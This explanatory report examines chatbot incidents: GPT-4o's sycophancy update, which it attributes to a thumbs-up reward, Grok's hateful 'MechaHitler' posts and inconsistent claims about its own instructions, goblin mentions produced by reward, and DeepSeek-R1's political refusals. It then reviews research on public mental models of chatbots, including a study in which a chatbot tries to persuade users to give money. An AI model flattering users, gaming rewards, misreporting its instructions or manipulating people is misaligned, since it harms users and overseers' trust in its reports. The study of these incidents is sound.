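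OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the context of GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the model to keep mentioning goblins. The habit is still in the weights, so it can return when the instruction is removed. OpenAI gives no figure for how well the instruction works.

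### A flattering update to GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had made a more harmful change through training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that reached ChatGPT's users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the clicks probably increased sycophancy further, because they can favour agreeable answers.

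A small calculation shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 1 higher on clicks. Its total reward is 0.35 lower than the frank answer's when the main signal has 90% of the weight and clicks have 10%, but 0.10 higher when the weights are 60% and 40%. If the two answers start out equally likely and the KL penalty is β = 0.1, this change in weights raises the optimal probability of the flattering answer from 3% to 73%.

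OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because in laboratory studies the choice of preference data shifted models between honesty and kindness. But the company called it an early assessment, and did not report training the same update without the clicks. It also found that memory, which works by adding text to the context, made sycophancy worse in some cases. Willison (2025), commenting on *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had already been suspicious of the memory feature, though he accepted that OpenAI had not shown it to be the cause. So the change came mainly from training, but perhaps not entirely.

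OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and staff compare the results with those from the old one. These users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI decided to release it. An A/B test is a controlled experiment, but this one relied on measures such as clicks and preferences, so it was badly suited to detecting a model that pleased people too much.

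### Grok's system prompt

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things, such as how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The company had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

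*xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that xAI had restored the old prompt by 16 May. On 15 May, Grok had also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this may have been a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general. If so, the effect of an instruction can spread to other topics, much as the effect of a reward can. But the evidence is thin, because the text of that prompt came from Grok itself and xAI did not say whether the two incidents were connected.

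Grok's statements about its instructions are unreliable. It told some users that it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real, but told the news channel CNBC that it was not programmed to promote the idea. A model can repeat its system prompt accurately, because the prompt is in its context, but it can also make one up.

Changes to the prompt may not explain all the changes in Grok's behaviour that year. Tests in April found that it no longer described Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had stayed the same. The Decoder suspected that xAI had fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output in some other way, but nobody outside the company could check this.

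The worst incident came on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update had accidentally added a set of outdated instructions to those Grok received. Staff tested which lines were responsible, partly by ablation (removing something to see what changes), and blamed three of them:

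- One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- One told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- One told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused.

Removing lines from a prompt while the weights stay the same is the right experiment and the most direct causal test in any of these incidents, but xAI published only its conclusions. It also claimed, in a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This claim is too strong, because a reply depends on the weights as well as the context. The weights may well have been the same on 6 July and 8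 July, in which case they can't explain the change, but a differently trained model might have been only rude in response to the same three lines.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a part. She points to another instruction, which xAI had added over the 4 July weekend, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI does not seem to have considered this instruction the cause. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* describes a similar line in the published prompt for Grok 4 after the incident, with the condition that such claims be well substantiated. Grok 4 had also been basing its opinions on what Musk might have said, so xAI used the new prompt to tell it to rely on independent analysis.

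### How quickly developers could reverse the changes

| Incident | Cause, according to the developer | Remedy | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorised change to the system prompt | Old prompt restored | About two days at most |
| Grok, July 2025 | Outdated instructions in the context | Bot suspended, instructions deleted | 16 hours until suspension |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training with a new mix of rewards | New system prompt, then the previous model | Prompt about two days after the full release; rollback about 24 hours more |
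| Goblins, from November 2025 | Reward for a personality, then reuse of the model's answers | Personality retired, reward removed, data filtered, instruction added | Still present in GPT-5.5 in April 2026 |

The software sends the system prompt with each request, so a corrected version can take effect almost at once. Most of the delay in the Grok cases came from noticing the problem and finding its cause. But the correction applies only to new replies. *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reports that xAI also had to remove posts that Grok had already published.

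OpenAI also used a quick system prompt change to deal with a fault in GPT-4o's weights. It changed the prompt late on Sunday night, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The company spread the rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first and paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

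OpenAI removed the flattery within a day by restoring the earlier weights rather than retraining the model, which also meant losing any improvements in the update. The goblin habit was harder to reverse because it had grown over several models. Going back to a model from before GPT-5.1 would have sacrificed months of other improvements, so OpenAI had to correct the training and wait for a new model. How quickly a developer can reverse a change made by training therefore depends largely on whether it still has an acceptable earlier version.

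### The limits of incident reports

All these explanations come from the companies whose products misbehaved, and they rest on private conversations, reward scores and test results that outsiders can't examine. They may still be true, and OpenAI was fairly candid in its report on GPT-4o about its decision to launch despite the testers' doubts. xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts after May 2025, which is an improvement, but nobody can tell from a prompt alone how a model will respond to it.

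The reports also lack the control groups needed to establish causes. OpenAI would have to train the same GPT-4o update with and without the clicks, then compare the two models, to show that the clicks made GPT-4o flatter its users. It would also have to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward to show that this reward caused the mentions of goblins. Comparing the weeks before and after a launch gives much weaker evidence, because users' requests change too. For example, a popular fantasy game could increase mentions of goblins in any chatbot's answers. The goblin investigation partly avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same task, and samples with and without the Nerdy prompt, but the GPT-4o report contains no such comparison.

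Companies write reports when a change has gone visibly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often a new prompt or reward works as intended, or how many quirks go unnoticed. OpenAI checked for "goblin" in November only because one researcher happened to have seen the word a few times.

### DeepSeek-R1: refusals in the weights and in the filters

Outsiders can better investigate the cause of a chatbot's behaviour when the developer publishes the model's weights. DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, and users of its website soon found that the chatbot would not discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. They wanted to know whether the refusals came from the model or from software around it.

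An early comparison suggested that filters in the website's software were blocking answers. Fortune (2025) ran a version of R1 with 8 billion weights on a laptop, and it answered questions about Tiananmen and the suppression of the Uyghurs. But this was a "distilled" version, meaning another developer's smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. It had different weights from the model on the website as well as no filters, so the test could not show which difference explained the answers.

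In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the full R1 model. They collected questions on sensitive Chinese topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and discarded any that at least one of three other models flagged as harmful. This left questions that R1 would not answer properly for political reasons rather than the safety reasons that most developers share. The final collection contains 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored.

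R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it left the reasoning blank in the censored answers. In 97.3% of these cases it gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the other 2.7% it refused outright. The behaviour persists when people run the model on their own computers rather than DeepSeek's servers, so at least part of it must come from the weights.

The researchers selected these prompts because R1 censored them, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors a topic. To measure this, they generated 30 new questions on each of 96 topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics. It censored at least two thirds of the questions on each of the three least affected topics that the researchers name, which include the Dalai Lama and the Great Leap Forward.

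The researchers also gave the original 10,030 prompts to other models. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13% of them. Six distilled models, which had learned to reason from R1's answers, censored 0.3% or less. The gap between R1 and V3 is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers chose the prompts for their effect on R1. The gap still suggests that much of the behaviour came from R1's own post-training, but the test can't show whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning was responsible.

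When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. A filter that looked for English or Chinese keywords would miss all the Farsi questions, whereas a tendency trained into the weights can partly carry over to other languages.

DeepSeek's website also has filters. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes an external "risk control system" for the official service. The system's review prompt lists standards for judging the model's answers, including compliance with local policies and laws.

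Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, observed such filters in use. In March 2025 they put 80 questions to five Chinese chatbots, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and repeated each test five times. They recorded the data passing between their browser and each company's servers. DeepSeek's service, which was running V3 at the time, blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once. It could block a question before the model started, after a web search, or while the answer was arriving.

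In the third kind of block, the model had often written nearly a whole answer, which might appear briefly on the screen before an error message replaced it. For example, DeepSeek blocked answers to "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because they contained the name Xi Jinping. In such cases the weights produced the answer and the filter withheld it, whereas when R1 refuses on a private computer, the refusal comes from the weights.

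Filters on questions were also much more consistent than filters on answers. When DeepSeek blocked a question before the model started, it did so in all five tests. Across all five services, only 29 of the 349 questions affected by answer filters had their answers blocked in every test. This makes sense because the question is the same in each test but the model samples a different answer.

R1 may also leave sensitive material out of the answers it does give. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) counted keywords for 99 frequently censored topics and found that nearly all of them appeared more often in R1's reasoning than in its final answers. The paper interprets this as suppression, but the raw counts are weak evidence because the reasoning is often longer than the answer, and longer texts usually contain more keywords.

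*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares nine models' responses to 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of them and GPT-4o refused none. Chinese models also refused more often than foreign ones when asked in English, and the gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so a lack of suitable training text can't fully explain the gap. Pan and Xu think government regulation is an important factor, but caution that their study is observational and does not establish the cause.

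### Small failure rates and long tasks

Chinese companies have a practical reason to add filters to a model that already refuses. Ablove and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse is too unreliable for companies that must meet strict legal requirements, because the model's answers vary and users can often get around its refusals.

Unreliability matters even more when a language model works as an agent, which carries out a long task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Instructions and training can make an unwanted step very unlikely, but not impossible. A chatbot that failed in 0.1% of its answers would seem very reliable, but an agent with a 0.1% chance of overstepping its instructions at each step, independently of the others, has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps. Developers can also use the software around an agent to restrict what it is able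 to do, for example by not giving it the password to a payment system.

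## Surveys and interviews on how people think chatbots work

Most American adults know what a chatbot does, but far fewer choose the right description of how it works. The evidence comes from a few national surveys and some small interview studies. They cover simpler questions than how attention or RLHF works, such as whether a chatbot looks up its answers and whether talking to it trains it.

### The Searchlight survey

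In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. Their own analysis focused on attitudes to AI, but they also published the full data. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, used it to find out what people know. When asked what chatbots do, 86% correctly answered that they write text and answer questions. Two questions about how chatbots work went much worse:

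| Question | Answer chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What does the AI do when someone asks it a question? | Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guesses the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
| | Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | Nothing, because a person in the background writes the answer | 6% |
| How did it learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
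| | Programmers wrote down rules for writing | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |

College graduates and frequent users were more likely to know how chatbots learn to write. But experience did not help with the first question, where 27% of regular users chose next-word prediction and 44% chose the database. The survey's margin of error is 3.2 percentage points for the whole sample, but it would be nearly 6 points for the group who used chatbots at least sometimes, about 30% of respondents. The survey therefore can't detect a small advantage for users, although its results make a large one unlikely.

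Someone who imagines a chatbot as a database would expect a new question to change its behaviour by retrieving a different entry, and someone who imagines a script would expect the company to change it by rewriting a line. Neither idea explains why the words "reply formally" can alter every sentence of a letter that nobody has written before, or why OpenAI could not simply delete the goblins from GPT-5.5.

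Mishra worries that people who believe in the database will trust a chatbot's answers too much. That is plausible, but these totals can't confirm it. In the same survey, 51% knew that AI "hallucination" means making things up. Anywhere from none to all of the 45% who chose the database could have been among them.

### What a multiple-choice question can reveal

Some of the 28% who chose next-word prediction may not have known the answer. The four shares add up to 100%, so the results include no undecided respondents, and those with no idea probably guessed. If everyone had ruled out the person in the background and guessed evenly among the other three answers, each would have received about a third, which is more than next-word prediction received. The survey is therefore good evidence that people find the idea of a database attractive, but it doesn't reliably show how many know about next-word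 prediction.

Some of the wrong answers are partly right. Many chatbots now search the web, so a user who has seen one list its sources may reasonably say that it looks things up, although the model still writes the reply. The answer about people typing in answers roughly describes supervised fine-tuning, and it is the closest of these options to human feedback. But in RLHF people mostly compare answers that the model has written, and none of the options Mishra lists describes this.

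Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026) reports the results of an open question, asked in February 2026, about what technology first comes to mind when people think of AI. About three in ten US adults named chatbots, and only 3% named search engines. Few people therefore associate AI with search engines unprompted, but someone who thinks of ChatGPT first may still believe that it works like a search engine.

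Asking people to rate their own knowledge is easier than testing it, but the ratings are weak evidence of what they know. In a Quinnipiac University poll (2025), 12% of Americans felt they knew a great deal about AI and another 35% a good amount. They may have been thinking of the news or of using AI at work, and could still be wrong about how a chatbot produces a sentence.

### Interviews and drawings

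An interviewer can ask what someone means by "looks up". Zhan, Xu and colleagues interviewed 12 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States for *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024). All 12 had received false or misleading answers from ChatGPT. Four said it mines or scrapes data from the internet and also generates text by prediction, two descriptions they would have had to choose between in the Searchlight survey. Another interviewee, a chef, believed all of ChatGPT's information came from what users typed in.

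The interviewees rated their own knowledge from limited to extensive, but their descriptions were very similar. Only six gave a reason for the false answers. Three of them said ChatGPT tries to put together something that sounds right whatever the question, which is fairly close to how specialists would explain it. The other three suspected misread prompts or errors in the training data, or gave other reasons.

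In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), 19 regular or occasional chatbot users drew diagrams of how a chatbot turns their input into a reply and how the company uses that input to improve the chatbot. The interviewers then showed them a diagram of how the system really works. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drawings and explanations fell into three mental models of how ChatGPT generates responses and two of how it improves. Nine of the 19 had a technical background, so the group probably knew more than most users.

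Wang and colleagues studied how people think chatbots handle personal data. They had 21 people go through most of a hotel booking with Gemini, which used Google's own hotel search, and with ChatGPT, which used Expedia's. The participants then drew where they thought their data went. The drawings and interviews revealed four mental models, which differed in the chatbot's role. In one, the chatbot represented its parent company. People had simpler and more consistent ideas about ChatGPT's arrangement, and they trusted it more, even though it passed data to a second company. A simple mental model can therefore make people more comfortable even when they are no better informed.

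Mental models also affect how people interpret a strange reply. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical answers. People with a computing background or a lot of experience treated such answers as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model had decided to give them, found this uncanny, and became more afraid of AI in general. A user who knows that the software draws each token at random can attribute a strange answer to chance instead.

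Interviews like these are good for finding beliefs that survey designers didn't think of, but they can't establish how common a belief is. If one user in ten holds some belief, a random sample of 12 users has a 28% chance of including nobody who holds it. These samples also weren't random, because they consisted of volunteers who already used chatbots, whereas 42% of the adults in the Searchlight survey had never used one.

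It is also hard to tell whether people mean their descriptions of chatbots literally. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* found that interviewees in the United States and India had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information, so they used words such as "thinking" and "reading". People also say that a car doesn't want to start, but they don't believe it has wishes. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) used focus groups to study how laypeople explain the way chatbots work. According to Lin, their work shows that these explanations influence how people use chatbots.

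The way chatbots write may encourage people to compare them to humans. *Helpful, harmless, honest* argues that RLHF probably makes a model's text seem to come from a person with beliefs and emotions, for example when the model writes "I'm sorry". If so, RLHF has contributed to people's misunderstanding of chatbots. But it can't be the only cause, because base models learn from text by people who write "I", and supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to answer as an assistant before preference training begins.

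### Does chatting train the model?

Many chatbots let users choose whether the company may train on their conversations. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support about this choice and eight other privacy controls. Each person rated four of the nine controls. The most common concern about the training opt-out was that people did not understand how training works. One participant was unsure whether the information would train "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot".

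Changing a model's weights normally affects everyone who uses it, because all users share the same weights. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is nervous about a job interview on Friday. The context and any memory feature can carry this into later replies to her, but not into other users' conversations. If she has allowed training on her conversations, the company may include this one in the data for a future model. That would change the weights everyone uses, though probably by very little, and the future model would not necessarily contain any information about her.

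Switching off memory therefore affects what the software adds to her later conversations, and opting out of training affects what the company may use to change the weights. Neither setting necessarily deletes the conversation from the company's servers.

In the study by Kwesi and colleagues, people felt less protected by the training opt-out than by any other control. Its odds of getting a higher rating were about a quarter of those for a button that deletes conversations. Some doubted that the setting worked and feared that their words would turn up in other people's sessions. That fear has some basis, since language models can memorise passages from their training data and other people can sometimes extract them.

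The survey probably understates the confusion, because it gave participants a definition of each control and excluded anyone who failed to pick out the right definition in two or more of four checks. The remaining participants could recognise what the opt-out was for, but many still didn't know what training would do with their conversations.

### Lin's six misconceptions

*Six misconceptions about large language models* is an attempt to organise such errors. Lin calls them folk theories, meaning informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology, and stresses that researchers can hold them too. In this account each theory starts from something true and then confuses two or more things that ought to be kept apart:

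| Belief | What is true in it | What it confuses |
|---|---|---|
| A language model is just autocomplete | Base models learn to predict the next token | The training task and the finished product |
| It produces the average of the internet | Pretraining learns which continuations are likely | All the possible answers and the one that sampling produced |
| It only copies its training data | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Information in the weights, in the context and in outside storage |
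| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights are fixed, but products may store conversations | The same three places |
| RLHF is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Changes to the weights and software around the model |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Doing a task well and having beliefs or intentions |

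The table shows how an accurate slogan can mislead. "It predicts the next word" correctly describes what the model calculates, but someone can wrongly infer from it that a chatbot with a calculator and a search engine can't do reliable arithmetic or report today's news.

The fifth belief is the most relevant to RLHF. People who hold it imagine a base model with no values, to which the company has added politeness, refusals and censorship. If they were right, removing these additions would reveal what the model "really" thinks without weakening its abilities. Lin objects that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's skills, and that the base model was never neutral. Experiments on weights and activations broadly support the first objection, although training often leaves old abilities in place.

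The example of DeepSeek-R1 makes the belief easier to understand, because its website had real filters on top of the refusals in its weights. Lin also reports that independent groups have fine-tuned or edited R1 to answer political questions it used to refuse, while largely keeping its other abilities. So a trained behaviour can be partly reversible, and some people may mean only this when they call it a filter. But those groups had to change the weights again to reverse the behaviour, and this does not recover an original, neutral R1.

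Lin's article doesn't establish how many people believe in the removable filter. It calls the belief "a common view", but it is an argued perspective with no data of its own, and none of the publishers' AI policies it examines as case studies contain the belief. Its taxonomy is more useful for working out what is wrong with a claim than for estimating what the public thinks. Surveys do provide some support for two of the other entries. The 45% who chose the database in the Searchlight survey hold something like the third belief, and the participants who were unsure what the training opt-out did had trouble with the fourth.

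### "Attention", "reward" and "feedback"

Technical terms can themselves cause misunderstandings. In the Searchlight survey, 21% of people thought that an AI hallucination meant the AI "creates images in its mind". That is close to the word's literal meaning, but in AI the term refers to a false answer. "Attention" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback" are also made up of ordinary words with misleading associations, though the survey figures don't measure how many people they mislead.

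An attention head only calculates a weighted average, whereas a person who pays attention to an instruction notices it and puts other things aside. The natural conclusion that a chatbot broke an instruction because it wasn't paying attention can be partly right, since researchers got models to follow more instructions by raising the attention weights. But a model can also fail to follow an instruction that gets a high weight.

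In RLHF, a "reward" is only a number used to update the model's weights, though the word suggests something the model receives and enjoys. The training program does not normally show the model this number, and ordinary conversations don't involve one. If a user writes "well done", those words join the context and may make the next reply more cheerful, but they don't reinforce the previous answer. The term can also lead people to say that a trained model wants high scores. Training can produce answers that score well for bad reasons, as it did with the goblins, but the update formula gives this result whether or not the model wants anything.

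The word "feedback" causes a more practical problem, because users also give chatbots feedback. Someone who types "that's wrong" may expect the chatbot to learn from the correction, as a colleague would. The correction can improve the next reply, but it does not change the model's weights. In interviews by Zhan and colleagues, four people said that ChatGPT's answers improved after they corrected it, and all four had given it explicit instructions. Five others saw no improvement. These numbers are small and based on memory, but they are consistent with how the model uses context, since a description of the error gives it much more useful information than "that's wrong".

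In RLHF, the feedback usually comes from people hired to compare answers. A user's click on a thumbs-down button can affect the model only in later training, together with the clicks of many other people. A rater who prefers one of two answers has not necessarily checked the facts in either, although the phrase "human feedback" may suggest that experts have checked them.

Specialists bear some responsibility for this. Lin cites research showing that computer scientists increasingly describe their systems in human terms, and that news coverage does so even more. Switching to technical terms such as "softmax-weighted averaging" would not solve the problem, because most people would stop reading. Mishra, who analysed the survey data, admits that they may not fully understand attention mechanisms either, and thinks it is more important for the public to know that a chatbot generates its answers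 and can get them wrong.

### What laypeople miss and what specialists can't explain

Most of the errors in these surveys and interviews come from not knowing facts that specialists have known since before the first chatbot of this kind was built. Examples are the belief that a chatbot retrieves finished answers from a database and the expectation that a correction typed today will change the model for everybody tomorrow. It takes only a few minutes to outline how a model predicts tokens and how training changes its weights, and researchers have tested the effects of such explanations.

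Specialists would struggle with other questions. Developers don't code a model's internal representations by hand, as the International AI Safety Report 2026 points out, so they have no plan showing what each part is for. Researchers can sometimes trace a single answer through the network, as in the Aunt Sally example, but they can't yet do this for everything a chatbot writes. They also can't reliably predict the side effects of training, such as the hostile answers GPT-4o gave to ordinary questions after it was trained on insecure code.

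Outsiders usually can't see a closed model's training data, its rewards or the filters around it. A ChatGPT user who wondered about the goblins in late 2025 had no way to discover the reward for the Nerdy personality, even with a perfect understanding of attention and RLHF, and OpenAI itself took months to find it.

Surveys of public understanding should distinguish between these cases. "I don't know" would be a sign of ignorance if the question were the one about the database, but it would often be the best answer a specialist outside the company could give to why a particular chatbot refused a particular request.

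## Experiments on what a short explanation changes

Many people have wrong beliefs about how chatbots work. Researchers have found in randomised experiments that short explanations can change what people believe about language models and how readily they accept a model's answers, but the effects on behaviour are small and vary between experiments. It is much less clear whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do.

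### Machines, tools or companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared three videos that presented a language model as a machine, a tool or a companion. In November 2024 they recruited 470 US adults online, excluding anyone with programming experience or more than basic knowledge of AI. They randomly assigned each person to one of the videos or to no video. The videos were all under five minutes long and shared a narrator, much of their wording and a passage on learning from huge amounts of text.

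In the machine video, the narrator describes how a language model repeatedly predicts the next word, using attention to find clues in the text and then sampling from the most probable words. The example is "My favorite summer activity is going to the…". "Favorite" suggests something pleasant, "to" suggests a place, and "summer" narrows down the places. The model might continue with "beach", "waterpark" or "mountains". The narrator also briefly outlines pretraining.

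This explanation is a fair outline of prediction, but it covers only part of why a model's behaviour can be changed. It doesn't mention fine-tuning or human preferences, so viewers can't learn how a company makes a chatbot more polite. It also compares attention to a reader noticing clues, which is close to the everyday meaning of "attention".

The tool video mostly shows uses and gives advice. In one example, a user asks for a more formal version of a draft email to his boss, and the greeting changes from "Hi Michael!" to "Dear Michael". Viewers see that context changes the output but don't learn how. Only the companion video mentions human feedback. Its narrator claims that feedback and real conversations give a model "the ability to show empathy and compassion".

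People who watched the machine video also answered four comprehension questions. Three were multiple-choice: what the mechanism for understanding context is called (attention), how a model typically selects the next word (by sampling from the most likely ones), and how it generates text (by repeated prediction, not by copying or using search engines). The fourth was whether models need a lot of data. The question about generating text addresses a common mistake. The one about attention tests only whether people remember the name, which they can do without knowing what attention does.

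### Beliefs and confidence

Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues sorted the 40 capacities into three groups:

| Capacities | Companion video | Other groups, including no video |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
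| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The companion video raised the ratings, while the machine and tool videos did not reliably change them. Emotional ratings were already too low for a video to reduce them much, but cognitive ratings were not. A viewer may accept that a model works by predicting words and still think it knows things, since predicting words well seems to require knowledge. Specialists also disagree about some of these capacities, so a lower rating would not necessarily have shown better understanding.

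The researchers asked viewers to base their ratings partly on what they had just learned from the video, so some of the companion video's effect may come from people repeating its claims. Repetition probably doesn't explain all of the effect, because it remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video refers to.

People who watched a video were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47 out of 7). This is poor evidence that they had learned something correct, because the videos can't all have brought viewers closer to the truth. The machine video describes a program that models the statistics of language, while the companion video describes a social being that understands its users.

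The machine video also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. They rated this ability 5.15, compared with 5.39 after the tool video and 4.70 without a video. Of the two videos, only the tool video gives advice on writing prompts. The first study did not test whether either group had become better at getting a model to do what they wanted.

### Reliance on contradictory answers

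In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants. The companion video had much the same effect on beliefs as before. The researchers also added a task in which each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, with the help of answers from a fictitious language model called Theta. GPT-4o had written these answers in advance. Half of them were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One answer, for example, states that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the Jamaican government has banned diving there, and then that tour companies offer dives.

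The researchers measured reliance by how often people gave the same answer as Theta. Overall, the videos made no significant difference: people agreed with Theta 75.1% of the time after the machine video and 75.8% without a video. But people who had watched the machine video reacted more strongly to contradictions:

| Agreement with Theta | Consistent answers | Contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
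| All participants | 85% | 62% |
| Machine video | 87% | 57% |

The first row includes the people who watched the machine video, so the other three groups must have agreed with about 64% of the contradictory answers. Each person saw four such answers, so the difference is roughly one extra rejected answer for every three or four people. The effect is small, but this comparison was part of the planned main analysis, so it is less likely to be a chance result from searching the data. People who know that a model samples one word at a time may be more alert to contradictions, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

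Participants answered correctly 67% of the time when Theta's answer was right and 25% when it was wrong. Accuracy was about 45% with or without contradictions. This follows from the design, because contradictory answers were right as often as consistent ones. Someone who accepted every answer would have got four of the eight questions right, and so would someone who accepted every consistent answer and rejected every contradictory one. The machine video's extra caution therefore could not have improved anyone's expected score. It could help in ordinary use if contradictions are more common in wrong answers. Chen and colleagues report accuracy by type of answer, not by video.

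Doing the task also lowered people's ratings of the model's cognitive capacities. Among people who had watched the companion video, the average was 5.83 for those who rated the model before the task and 5.41 for those who rated it afterwards. Among those who had watched the tool video, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. These differences are about as large as the companion video's effect on cognitive ratings in the first study, so using an unreliable model for a quarter of an hour may influence people as much as watching a video about it.

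### Other kinds of teaching

A written explanation had less encouraging results in a school. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly gave some final-year pupils a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. The pupils then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and the text did not reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary of the same title, the text made pupils more likely to ignore correct suggestions. It seems to have made them more suspicious without helping them tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

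Simple warnings have the same weakness. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested one in a randomised trial on clinical decisions and found it ineffective. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people sorted images with the help of an unreliable AI system. Urging them to be sceptical tended to make their performance worse.

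An interactive tutorial worked better. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They first predicted tokens, then imitated example answers, and finally chose the better of two acceptable answers, as in RLHF. The screen showed a loss or reward that changed with their choices. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to charity, hand over money for no good reason, or book a particular hotel.

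Among the 274 participants, the tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the control group had been persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would have been. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 4% to 65%. The participants also knew they would not lose real money.

We can't attribute this result to knowledge of how models work, because the tutorial also included examples of manipulation and showed how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. The history video was not designed to teach people about persuasion, so the tutorial's warning about it may account for most of the effect. People also rated their own AI literacy higher after the tutorial, but these ratings did not explain who resisted persuasion. The tutorial group gave in less often to both the charity appeal and the request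 for money without a cause, so the tutorial may have increased resistance in general.

More teaching does not necessarily protect people from a model's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Those randomly assigned suggestions with deliberate errors did worse than those given correct ones. Since all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

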